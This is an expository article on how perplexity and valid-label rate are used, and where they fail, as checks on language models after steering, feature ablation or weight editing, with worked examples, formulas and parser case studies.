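# Perplexity and valid-label rate as checks on language models after an intervention

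## Interventions, perplexity and valid labels

Researchers use perplexity and valid-label rate to check whether a language model still works after they have changed something inside it. Perplexity measures how predictable a piece of text is to a language model. When a prompt asks for an answer from a fixed list, valid-label rate is the share of answers that come from that list. Neither measure needs a human reader, so researchers can use them on thousands of outputs. But output can score well on either one even if a human reader would immediately reject it.

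*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) studies stereotypes with a prompt that lists eight occupations (editor, janitor, teacher, engineer, driver, writer, CEO, hairdresser) and instructs the model to write Black, White, Asian or Hispanic after each one. It checks the results with both perplexity and valid-label rate. An occupation has no race, so any pattern in the labels reflects associations inside the model. The experimenters switch off some internal features, patterns of activity that seem to contribute to the stereotype, and run the prompt again. If the labels now look less stereotyped, the intervention may have worked, but a broken model can also look less biased. It might answer "Unknown" for half the list, assign labels at random, or trail off into dashes and full stops. Researchers therefore need to establish that the model can still do the task before they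 treat the new labels as a finding.

### What the interventions do

An intervention here is a deliberate change to a trained model's activations, features or weights, with the purpose of altering one behaviour.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The researcher usually adds a fixed direction while the model is writing, so the activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets its strength. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) built such a direction from 50 pairs of prompts, one asking for an unconventional story and the other for a plain one. They averaged the activations over each story and subtracted the plain average from the unconventional one. Adding this direction made the models more creative but had the unintended effect of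 making them less accurate on trivia questions.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a standard explanation for such side effects, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap and a push along one can move others. As the push grows, or accumulates from token to token, the activations can also drift away from anything the model normally produces. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) links this drift to worse fluency and repetitive text. How large a push a model can tolerate depends on the model. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, measured typical activation lengths of about 100 in one small model and about 2,200 in another, so an offset that steers the second could severely disrupt the first.

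Feature ablation needs a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of features, z = φ(W<sub>e</sub>h + b<sub>e</sub>), where φ keeps nearly every entry at zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of h, ĥ = W<sub>d</sub>z + b<sub>d</sub>. To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its entry in z to zero and decodes the result. A more careful version, which *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) follows, also adds back the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, before returning the activation to the model. Without that step, the model's output would reflect the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the ablation.

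Features don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how one concept, such as punctuation, can split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, while two things that often occur together can end up in a single feature. Ablating that merged feature removes both. It is also possible that removing any hundred active features would harm the model. The sensible control is to ablate an equal number of other features with similar activity, and in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* the chosen features had a specific effect beyond that control.

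Weight editing changes a model's stored numbers, so the change persists for every later input. Researchers use it to replace a fact or erase a topic. The same weights serve many other inputs, and a precise edit should leave unrelated text unchanged. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) tests this by taking ordinary Wikipedia sentences, replaying the same random draws through the edited model, and measuring how far the new sentences depart from the old ones. An edit can also damage text closely related to its target. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that without the part of the training objective that protects fluency, the erasure still succeeded, but the model wrote gibberish when a prompt touched the erased concept. The larger models tested did not need this protection.

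### Perplexity

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The log-probability is the logarithm of that number: zero for a certainty, and further below zero the less likely the token. Perplexity averages the log-probabilities over a text of N tokens, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm:

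PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token) )

where each probability takes the earlier tokens into account.

Suppose a scoring model gives the three tokens of "editor - Asian" the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, which average −1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. As *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains, a perplexity of 4 corresponds to a uniform choice among four tokens at every step. If the last token were instead something bizarre with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would rise to 20.

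Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the vocabulary and the kind of text, so no value is good or bad in itself. *Mind the Gaps* cites 17.5 as a strong word-level result on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the ordinary responses of an unsteered model averaged 2.27. These two figures are not comparable. The change from a baseline under one fixed setup is informative, so many studies report it as a ratio or a percentage. Some instead report cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability, whose exponential is perplexity. A rise of 0.10 in cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by about 1.1.

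### Three measurements with one name

A perplexity needs a text and a model to score it, and papers on interventions fill those two places in three different ways.

Output perplexity measures how unpredictable the changed model's text is to a separate, unchanged model. Shan and Mueller used GPT-2 Large, an older public model, as the scorer. So did *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), under the name "generative perplexity". Others use the original model with the intervention removed. Output perplexity is good at catching broken grammar, stray symbols and sudden switches of language, but it often misses loops because the tenth repetition of a phrase is very easy to predict. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports high perplexity for incoherent text and low perplexity for strings like "contentment contentment". Pletenev found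 a setting where perplexity was only 1.15 times the baseline although one completion in ten had collapsed into repetition.

Using the original model as the scorer also complicates the measurement, because its probabilities reflect what it would have written, and a successful intervention is supposed to change that. *HeadEdit* (2026) acknowledges that its own measurements do not separate fluency from a change of meaning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) partly addresses the problem by giving the unsteered scorer a system prompt that calls for the desired behaviour, so that it assigns more probability to the kind of answer that steering should produce. The baseline is the response that the scorer writes under the same prompt.

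Corpus perplexity measures how well the changed model predicts a fixed body of human writing, compared with the model before the intervention. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, calls a version of it "cross-perplexity". A rise means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary language, so corpus perplexity is the natural check for broad damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) proposes it for that purpose, using 10,000 English sentences. The tools used to intervene can also raise perplexity. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, passed a small Llama model's activations through a standard autoencoder without steering or ablating anything, and cross-entropy rose by 0.10, which is roughly a 10% increase in perplexity.

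Corpus perplexity can also miss some kinds of damage. It may not reveal a tendency to loop, because the model only predicts the next token of existing text and never has to continue from its own mistakes. It won't reveal damage to a skill that the corpus doesn't exercise, and Wikipedia articles, for example, contain few lists of eight occupations with labels attached. A model that writes gibberish about one erased topic can still predict text about other topics well. Glazer and colleagues sensibly computed two perplexities, one for the stories that their altered models wrote and one for the models' predictions on WikiText-2, a fixed set of Wikipedia text.

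The remaining option is to have the changed model score its own output, which Parupudi (2025), in *Confidence, Not Perplexity*, calls self-perplexity. This can show whether an intervention has made the model's choices more or less concentrated, but it is a weak test of quality because the damaged model both writes the text and provides the probabilities used to score it. A model stuck in a loop will usually give the next repetition a high probability. Parupudi compared low-temperature answers with more random ones on 99 creative prompts, and the low-temperature answer had the lower self-perplexity every time. This is almost inevitable, since a low temperature makes the model pick tokens it already rates as likely. Self-perplexity also ignores the probabilities of the alternatives, so a chosen token with probability 0.4 counts the same whether the runner-up had 0.39 or 0.1.

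So a paper that reports "no increase in perplexity" has told its readers rather little until they know which model scored which text.

### Valid labels and correct ones

Valid-label rate is a much simpler quantity:

valid-label rate = answers in the permitted set ÷ all answers

If the model gives seven of the eight occupations a permitted label and writes "Unknown" for the other, the valid-label rate is 7/8, or 87.5%. The rate can change depending on how a program extracts the answers from the raw text and which answers it counts in the denominator.

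Researchers need the valid-label rate because they often drop invalid answers before computing anything else. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), where models chose among "no", "low", "medium" and "high", excludes unreadable answers from its agreement scores. It therefore reports that 98.49% of outputs were valid. If only 40% had been valid, a high agreement score would have described only that minority of outputs.

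An answer is valid if it uses one of the listed labels, even if it is wrong. Shan and Mueller also ran the prompt with education levels as the labels (High school, Associate, Bachelor, Master or Doctoral). "Physician - High school" is well formatted and valid, but wrong. "Physician - medical degree" is sensible English and a fair answer, but it is invalid because it isn't on the list. "Physician - - Doctoral.." contains the right label with stray punctuation, which would raise the perplexity, though a lenient parser would still accept the answer.

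The literature's terms blur the difference between a valid label and a correct one. Shan and Mueller describe valid-label rate as a measure of "semantic correctness", but "validity" is the better word, because their formula only tests whether a label belongs to the permitted set. The answer in the high-school physician example therefore gets full credit. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) separates the two ideas, with an output-validity rate for admissible labels and a strict accuracy that credits an answer only if it is both readable and right. The occupations and races in the opening example have no right answer, so strict accuracy can't be applied to them.

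Perplexity is one proxy for fluency, which is how natural and well-formed a text is, regardless of what it says. Another is a score from an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score another model's output. The two measures may disagree. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering*, a corrected form of steering had slightly higher mean perplexity than the plain form (2.60 against 2.48) but almost the same fluency score (4.00 against 3.98).

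A judge's coherence score depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. The coherence prompt in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reserves the top score of 100 for answers free of hallucinations, so a well-written but false answer loses points. The prompt in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) states that a false answer can still be coherent. An intervention that damages only factual accuracy could therefore lower the first score without changing the second.

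### KL divergence

One more measure turns up throughout this literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses how far one probability distribution P lies from a reference distribution R:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) × log( P(c) / R(c) )

The sum is over all options c. It is zero when P and R match, and swapping them generally changes the result.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of an original model and a trained one at each position in a text to measure directly how much the model has changed. A large change does not necessarily make the model worse. Zeng and colleagues built an autoencoder whose reconstructions lowered cross-entropy by 0.20, so the model predicted text better, even though the model's KL divergence from the original was several times higher than with the standard autoencoder.

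In the other use, the options are labels. Shan and Mueller compare the model's race labels for occupations with an even split across the four groups, and treat the divergence as bias. In label collapse, a model gives nearly every item the same permitted label. A model that answers "White" every time has a divergence of log 4, about 1.39, and a perfect valid-label rate. A model that picks among the four labels at random also has a perfect valid-label rate, and over many prompts its divergence falls to about zero, the same as that of a model without stereotypes. To tell the random model from the one without stereotypes, experimenters need a task with known answers. Shan and Mueller used the same prompt with people's names in place of the occupations, and scored the labels against the race recorded for each name.

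## Mathematical reasons why perplexity can miss wrong answers

When names come with recorded races, experimenters can check each label against them. Perplexity doesn't use those records. It is calculated from the average surprisal (negative log probability) of all the tokens in the output, and in a labelling task most of those tokens are names, dashes and line breaks. A wrong label therefore makes up only a small part of the average, and the scoring model may assign it a high probability.

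### The dilution formula

Take an output of N tokens, m of which are labels. After an intervention the labels' average negative log-probability rises by d, while the other tokens keep their old probabilities. The sum over the text rises by m × d, so the average rises by md/N. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, which gives

PPL after ÷ PPL before = exp(md/N)

Surprise is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A token with probability 0.37 has a surprise of about 1 nat, one with probability 0.14 about 2, and one with probability 0.05 about 3. If every sixth token is a label and each label becomes 1 nat more surprising, perplexity is multiplied by exp(1/6), an 18% increase. If only one token in fifty is a label, the same increase in surprise per label raises perplexity by 2%. Real outputs won't follow the formula exactly, because a strange label can also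 make the next few tokens harder to predict.

Dilution can occur with long documents. A model reading a long government report needs distant passages to predict only a few of its words. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) identifies tokens that a reference model predicts easily given the full document but much less well given only the nearest 4,096 tokens. These made up 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 samples. Suppose a model could no longer use distant text, and its loss rose by 2 nats on these tokens only. Perplexity over these tokens would be about seven times as high, but perplexity over all tokens would rise by less than 3%.

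*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that this selective measure, LongPPL, tracks performance on long-document tasks, which ordinary perplexity often fails to do. However, the survey also reports that when researchers extended the context of a single model, LLaMA2-7B, by several methods, the versions' ordinary perplexities correlated with their task scores. This gives some support for using perplexity in intervention studies, which also compare versions of one model, although context extension is not meant to change particular answers.

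Scoring only the labels removes the dilution, but d still measures surprise rather than error. If the scorer assigns a wrong label the same probability as the right one, d is zero and perplexity does not change, however many of the tokens are labels.

### One output, four failures

An invented example shows how much the results of the two checks can differ. The prompt lists eight names, two from each of the four racial groups that Shan and Mueller used, and asks for a label after each name. The model writes 48 tokens, six to a line. One token on each line is the label, and all eight labels are correct. The scorer assigns a loss of 2 nats to each label and 1 nat to every other token, so the total is 56 nats, the average is 1.167 nats per token and the perplexity is 3.21.

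Four interventions then damage this output in four ways:

- (a) Every label becomes a different invalid word, at 3 nats each.
- (b) The labels stay right, but the model adds 16 junk tokens, such as stray dashes and full stops, at 3 nats each.
- (c) Every label becomes the same invalid word. It costs 3 nats the first time and 0.2 nats each time after that.
- (d) Every label becomes the same permitted word, "White" for instance, at 2 nats the first time and 0.2 after that.

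| Output | Nats ÷ tokens | Perplexity | Change | Valid-label rate | Right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 56 ÷ 48 | 3.21 | – | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| (a) Eight different invalid words | 64 ÷ 48 | 3.79 | +18% | 0% | 0 of 8 |
| (b) Right labels plus junk | 104 ÷ 64 | 5.08 | +58% | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| (c) One invalid word throughout | 44.4 ÷ 48 | 2.52 | −21% | 0% | 0 of 8 |
| (d) One permitted label throughout | 43.4 ÷ 48 | 2.47 | −23% | 100% | 2 of 8 |

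A researcher who rejects any intervention that raises perplexity by more than 20% would reject only (b), the one damaged output in which every answer is right. The damage in (b) is real, since the model no longer writes a clean list, and Shan and Mueller say they use perplexity to detect bad formatting. But perplexity can also rise sharply after a change that few readers would mind. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) deleted the last punctuation mark from passages of Wikipedia text, and average perplexity under GPT-2 Large rose from 169 to 280.

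Valid-label rate catches (a) and (c), but it misses (b) if the program reading the labels ignores the junk. Failure (d) passes both checks. Its perplexity is the lowest in the table, lower even than that of the undamaged output, and only a comparison with the recorded races shows that six of the eight labels are wrong.

It also helps to treat a large fall in perplexity as a warning. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a perplexity of 25.4 for real text under GPT-2, with highly repetitive text far lower and near-noise far higher. A two-sided rule with a 20% margin would flag (b), (c) and (d). It would still miss (a), and it couldn't distinguish (c) from (d), whose perplexities are 2.52 and 2.47. It would also miss the error if the model shuffled the right labels among the wrong names, as long as the scorer assigned the new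 pairings about the same probability as the old ones.

*When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a few percentiles of the per-token loss alongside the mean, which recovers some of the information lost in averaging. In the example, the median would not help because it is 1 nat in all five outputs. The 95th percentile rises from 2 nats to 3 in (a) and (b) and falls from 2 to 1 in (c) and (d), so it changes in all four cases but does not show whether the answers are right.

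Guo and colleagues also found the opposite error, a false alarm. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 120 made-up facts and scored only the tokens of the correct answers, so dilution was not a factor. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the data, the average loss rose by 60%, but the model's error rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. A few very surprising tokens had raised the average, while the typical token remained easy to predict.

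Another option is to trace a change in perplexity to particular tokens. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does this with pairs of sentences that differ in one pivotal word. On its stereotype task, the pivotal words explained up to half of the difference in perplexity, and full stops also contributed. In a labelling experiment, the same breakdown would show whether an 18% rise came from the labels or the dashes around them.

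### Why repetition lowers perplexity

Failures (c) and (d) depend on the assumption that a repeated label has a surprisal of only 0.2 nats, or a probability of 0.82. The scorer predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including any earlier copies, and in ordinary writing an earlier copy is good evidence that the token will appear again. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to come next. A model that learns to predict such text will learn this pattern.

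Induction heads are a known part of the mechanism. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes them as components of a Transformer that complete repeated pairs. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. In a list where "White" has followed the dash five times, the next dash makes "White" very likely.

Models raise the probability of repeated text much more than human writing would justify. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that only 0.02% of the sentences in a large Wikipedia corpus directly repeat the one before. Yet when a model trained on that corpus was shown the same sentence twice, more than 90% of the sentence's tokens had a higher probability the second time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they reached a ceiling. When Yan and colleagues repeated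 the sentence "Answer is A" to a LLaMA model, the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1, which reduced its negative log-probability from 3.5 nats to almost 0. Strings of random tokens showed the same effect, so repetition can lower perplexity even when the text makes no sense.

A list of labels is a weaker case because the names change from line to line. Yan and colleagues tested a similar case by keeping two tokens of a sentence fixed and replacing the others at random in each copy. When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, several repetitions raised the probability from about 0 to 0.4. When they were apart, it reached about 0.2. Keeping more tokens fixed strengthened the effect. The 0.82 in the example may therefore be too high. With 0.4 instead, a repeated label would add 0.92 nats, and perplexity in (d) would fall by 15% instead of 23%, so the collapsed output would still have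 lower perplexity than the correct one.

Wang and colleagues measured how much plain repetition lowers a text's perplexity under an outside scorer. They repeated the last ten tokens of each of 2,786 WikiText-2 texts twelve times and scored the results with GPT-2 Large. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84. Some very short texts with enormous perplexities inflate the starting average, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway, as the researchers point out. A better summary is the share of texts whose perplexity rose, which was 2.4% after one repetition of the last ten tokens and zero after three.

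Studies of text generation have also found that repetitive text can have low perplexity. In *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a sampling setting that discarded unlikely tokens made perplexity suspiciously low, and the samples were repetitive. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found surprisingly low perplexity in looping text. In a small set of continuations examined in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive one had one of the lowest perplexities.

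Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, give a formula that covers all these cases. Let Q be the distribution of text that the changed model writes and R the scorer's distribution. The average cost of Q's text to the scorer splits into two parts, so that

output perplexity = exp( KL(Q‖R) + H(Q) )

with both terms measured per token. KL is the divergence of the model from the scorer. H(Q) is the entropy of the model's text, which is high when the model writes many different things and low when it keeps writing the same ones. If an intervention lowers the entropy by 0.26 nats per token and leaves the divergence alone, perplexity falls by 23%, about as much as in (d), although the model has come no closer to the scorer's idea of normal text. Pynadath and colleagues therefore compare models at equal entropy, by running each one at a range of temperatures and plotting perplexity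 against entropy. Intervention studies could do the same with the model before and after the change.

Corpus perplexity can miss loops too, and whether a model falls into one can depend on very few tokens. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *FOCUS & RePAIR* that pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting some of its parts, can increase looping even when perplexity and task accuracy remain largely unchanged. When the most likely token was chosen at every step, 27% of the original model's continuations were repetitive, compared with 63% after pruning and retraining. Swapping two tokens where a loop began cut the original model's rate from 27% to 11%.

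Small changes in probability also compound once a loop has started. If a model has a 95% chance of continuing the loop at each token, it has a 0.6% chance of staying in it for 100 tokens. At 99% per token, the chance is 37%. Going from 95% to 99% lowers the loss on the loop-continuing token by only 0.04 nats, which will hardly change an average over a whole corpus.

### A scorer without the prompt

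Whether an answer is right depends on the question. "Jack - White" may be a correct line if the prompt asks for race, but it is invalid if the prompt asks for "Male" or "Female". Perplexity computed from the output alone is the same in both cases, so any cutoff will pass both or fail both.

Probability theory identifies what is missing. The log-probability of an answer given its prompt is

log p(answer | prompt) = log p(answer) + log [ p(answer, prompt) ÷ ( p(answer) × p(prompt) ) ]

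The last term measures how well the answer fits the prompt. A scorer that isn't given the prompt computes only log p(answer), which measures how likely the answer is by itself. A better scorer couldn't measure the fit either, because the text it receives doesn't include the prompt.

Perplexity is less likely to miss a wrong answer when the output repeats part of the question. In the example, each name appears just before its label, so a scoring model that has learned some associations with names could assign "Ming - Hispanic" a lower probability than "Ming - Asian". Shan and Mueller also ran a version in which the label comes first, as in "Asian - Ming", so a left-to-right model assigns the label a probability before the name appears. Any mismatch then affects the probability of the name instead, and perplexity computed over the labels alone would miss it.

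Giving the scorer the prompt is easy. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) scores responses with the unsteered model, gives it the same worked examples and question as the steered model, and averages only over the response tokens. Leaving the prompt out of the average matters because failure (a) in the example above would raise perplexity by 4% instead of 18% if 150 prompt tokens were included.

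Even then, perplexity measures only how likely the text is under the scoring model. In that experiment, the unsteered model assigned the steered answers to mathematics problems nearly as much probability as its own, while accuracy rose by almost five points on average. The steering changed which answers the model reached, but perplexity barely moved. It could presumably stay just as flat if accuracy fell.

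### A theorem about confident models

A model can fail with almost no effect on perplexity even when it has the prompt and researchers score the known right answer, which avoids both problems with outside scorers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a copying task. The prompt is a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and the model has to copy the string.

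The proof requires the model to be a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model must also be compact, meaning that the numbers encoding each token's position stay within a fixed, bounded region however long the text becomes. According to Veličković and colleagues, most common position encodings meet this condition. The model must always write its most probable next symbol, and every probability must be at least some small, fixed positive number. Finally, there must be an infinite string of bits, α, for which the model copies every initial segment correctly, giving each correct bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin.

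Under these assumptions, for every long enough stretch of α there is another string β of the same length that the model copies wrongly, and the log-perplexities of the two strings are arbitrarily close. If the model gives each bit of α a probability of at least 0.99, the log-perplexity of the failed copy can be as low as about 0.01 nats, a perplexity of 1.01. The failed copy's log-perplexity goes to zero only when the model is completely certain of α.

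The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). If two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in a small enough share of their positions, a compact decoder-only Transformer gives nearly the same next-token probabilities for both. How small the share must be depends on the model and on how close the probabilities have to be, but not on prompt length.

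The string β is α with one bit flipped. In a string of a thousand bits, the flip changes about 0.1% of the positions, and in a longer string it changes a smaller share. Once this share is small enough, the model's probabilities for β are so close to those for α that the same bit is still the most probable at every step. The model therefore writes α instead of β and gets the flipped bit wrong.

The loss on that mistake is large, but it is only one term in the average. If the model gives every bit a probability of at least one in ten billion, the loss on the wrong bit is at most 23 nats. Averaged over a thousand bits, this adds at most 0.023 nats per bit, which raises perplexity by about 2%, and the increase shrinks towards zero as the string grows. This is the dilution formula with m equal to 1. Continuity also guarantees that the model makes the mistake and that the loss on the other bits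 stays almost the same as before.

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They used a row of zeros as α and the same row with a one at the end as β. As the rows grew longer, the models kept copying α with high probability, but their probability of copying β collapsed, and the two perplexities moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisier because the model sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early. This is a fairly demanding test because the flipped bit is at the end of the row, and Pasten and colleagues had found that models react most to changes near the end of a sequence.

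The theorem guarantees that such failures exist, but it does not establish how common they are. The failing input is a near-copy of a long sequence that the model already handles well, which is very different from a list of eight names. The theorem also does not apply to some models. Pasten and colleagues found that scaling attention by the logarithm of the text's length, a factor that grows without bound, made models markedly more sensitive to small changes.

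### Confidence against accuracy

Dilution isn't the whole problem, because perplexity also mixes up how often a model is right with how sure it is. To separate the two, Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. If its accuracy is a, the log-perplexity of the right answers is

L = −a × log(c) − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

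Each right answer costs −log(c), and each mistake costs −log(1 − c), which grows very quickly as c approaches 1.

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65. If an intervention raises its accuracy to 88% and its confidence to 0.99, its perplexity rises to 1.75, so a researcher who relied on perplexity would conclude that the intervention had made the model worse. At a confidence of 0.99, the model would need an accuracy of 89.3% to match its original perplexity. Plotting this break-even accuracy against confidence gives what Veličković and colleagues call an iso-perplexity curve. Perplexity improves if the model's accuracy is above the curve and worsens if it is below. At full confidence, the break-even accuracy is 100%.

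The reverse can happen with an underconfident model. At 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6, perplexity is 1.81. If accuracy drops to 75% while confidence rises to 0.75, the model makes a quarter more mistakes, but perplexity improves to 1.75.

Real models don't have one fixed level of confidence, so Veličković and colleagues also trained a Transformer to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, log-perplexity and a standard accuracy score had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

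The experiment used one small model on a task that Transformers are known to find hard, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about other models and tasks. The more interesting result is that perplexity worked well on familiar inputs and failed on unfamiliar ones. Steering and ablation don't change the inputs, but they can push a model's activations outside their usual range. It seems plausible that confidence stops tracking accuracy there too, though this experiment doesn't test that.

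### What carries over to an outside scorer

The theorem and the iso-perplexity curves both concern perplexity computed from the studied model's own probabilities. In the copying task, the model also continues from its own earlier output. Of the measures used to check models after an intervention, corpus perplexity is the most similar to this perplexity. Only part of the analysis applies to output perplexity.

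The averaging argument applies in full whichever model does the scoring, because one wrong label among N tokens adds at most its own loss divided by N to the average loss. Continuity also applies if the scorer is a compact decoder-only Transformer. In a long enough output, changing one label then has little effect on the scorer's predictions for later tokens. The prediction for the token directly after the label may be an exception, because the continuity theorem requires both texts to end in the same token. Two long outputs that differ in a single answer will therefore have almost the same perplexity.

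The guarantee of a very low perplexity depends on the model's own confidence in α, so it doesn't hold when a separate model scores the text. That model may assign the whole text a high perplexity. The iso-perplexity curves don't apply either, because the intervention can change the text but not the scoring model. The nearest equivalent is the entropy term in the formula from Pynadath and colleagues. An intervention that makes the output less varied can lower its perplexity under a separate scorer, whether or not the answers are right.

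## How valid labels are counted

To calculate valid-label rate, a program extracts separate answers from untidy text and compares them with a list of permitted labels. The same output can score 12.5% or 87.5% depending on the rules for extracting answers. Valid-label rate therefore depends on the choice of rules, just as perplexity depends on the choice of scoring model.

### From text to percentage

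The model generates text, and a program called a parser splits it into pairs of items and labels. The program then normalises the labels by converting variants such as "PhD" to a standard form such as "Doctoral". It checks whether each label belongs to the permitted set and averages the results.

Suppose a prompt asks for the education level of eight occupations, and the permitted labels are High school, Associate, Bachelor, Master and Doctoral. In this invented example, the model writes:

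- teacher - Bachelor
- physician - PhD
- lawyer - Doctorate
- cook - high school
- nurse - Associate's degree
- engineer - Bachelor or Master
- janitor - None
- driver: High school

A strict parser splits each line at the dash, so it can't read the last line. Only "Bachelor" exactly matches a permitted label. Each row of the table adds one rule to those above it.

| Rule | Lines parsed | Valid labels | Share of parsed | Share of requested |
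|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split at the dash, exact spelling | 7 | 1 | 14% | 12.5% |
| Ignore capital letters | 7 | 2 | 29% | 25% |
| Convert variants to standard labels | 7 | 5 | 71% | 62.5% |
| Also split at a colon | 8 | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| If an answer names two labels, take the first | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The last rule is hard to defend because it attributes to the model a choice it didn't make. Shan and Mueller convert spellings like "PhD" and "Doctorate", but they filter out ambiguous answers along with "None" and "Unknown". The valid-label rate has to be calculated before this filtering, because it would always be 100% if invalid answers were removed first.

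Normalisation can also bias the comparison towards the original model. If researchers write their list of variants while reading the original model's output, the list will contain the spellings that model uses most. An intervention that shifts "PhD" to "D.Phil." would then lower the valid-label rate even though the answer means the same thing. Researchers can reduce this bias by fixing the rules in advance, applying them to both sets of outputs, and reading a sample of the rejected answers from each.

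Parsers fail often enough on real models to matter. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests with ten models. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on a multiple-choice test when its whole answer had to match the correct letter, and 80.0% when the answer only had to begin with that letter, because the model often gave the right letter and then continued in prose. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that bold, italic or boxed answers can also cause a parser to fail. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B when a parser graded the answers, but lower when human readers or an LLM judge did.

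The failure rate also varies widely between models and tasks. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the parser failed on 98.7% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to an easy science test, but read essentially all the answers from the 9-billion-parameter version. A small Llama model's failure rate was 5.2% on that test and 47.4% on a harder one. A parser that worked well on the original model may therefore work badly after an intervention, even if the new answers are clear to a person. Language also matters. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a standard script for mathematics answers that treats a full stop as the decimal point, so it can misread French and German numbers.

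Valid labels can be lost before parsing if generation stops too early. Berriche and colleagues found a test that stopped generation at the first line break. One reasoning model, Qwen3.6, always produced a line break before its answer, so it scored zero, but its score rose to 85.9% when they let it finish. Shan and Mueller cap each output at 160 tokens, which is enough for eight short lines, but an intervention that made the model write a long introduction could push the last few labels past the limit.

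A parser can also find answers that the model never gave. In another test that Berriche and colleagues examined, every request to GPT-5.4 failed because the test allowed five output tokens and the service required a limit of at least 16. The evaluation program stored the error messages as answers, found some letters from A to D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, accuracy was 81.4%. Elsewhere, Primus-Merged sometimes copied the list of options before discussing them, and the parser took the "A" at the top of the list as the model's answer. Shan and Mueller's prompts also name every permitted label, so a loose enough parser could credit a damaged model with valid labels for repeating its instructions.

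Some researchers now combine fixed rules with a language model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five text patterns in order, then prompts a small model to extract the answer letter and uses the model's answer if it returns one. This handles more formats, but a model prompted to find a label may return one even when the text contains none. Berriche and colleagues instructed their model to copy what the answer said without correcting or improving it. Human reviewers agreed with the model on all 80 randomly chosen cases and on 113 of 120 cases chosen for difficulty.

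### Coverage

Suppose the parser can read only three of eight requested lines, and all three have permitted labels. The valid-label rate is 100% if we divide by the number of parsed lines, but 37.5% if we divide by the number requested. Shan and Mueller divide by the number of parsed pairs, so their formula gives 100%.

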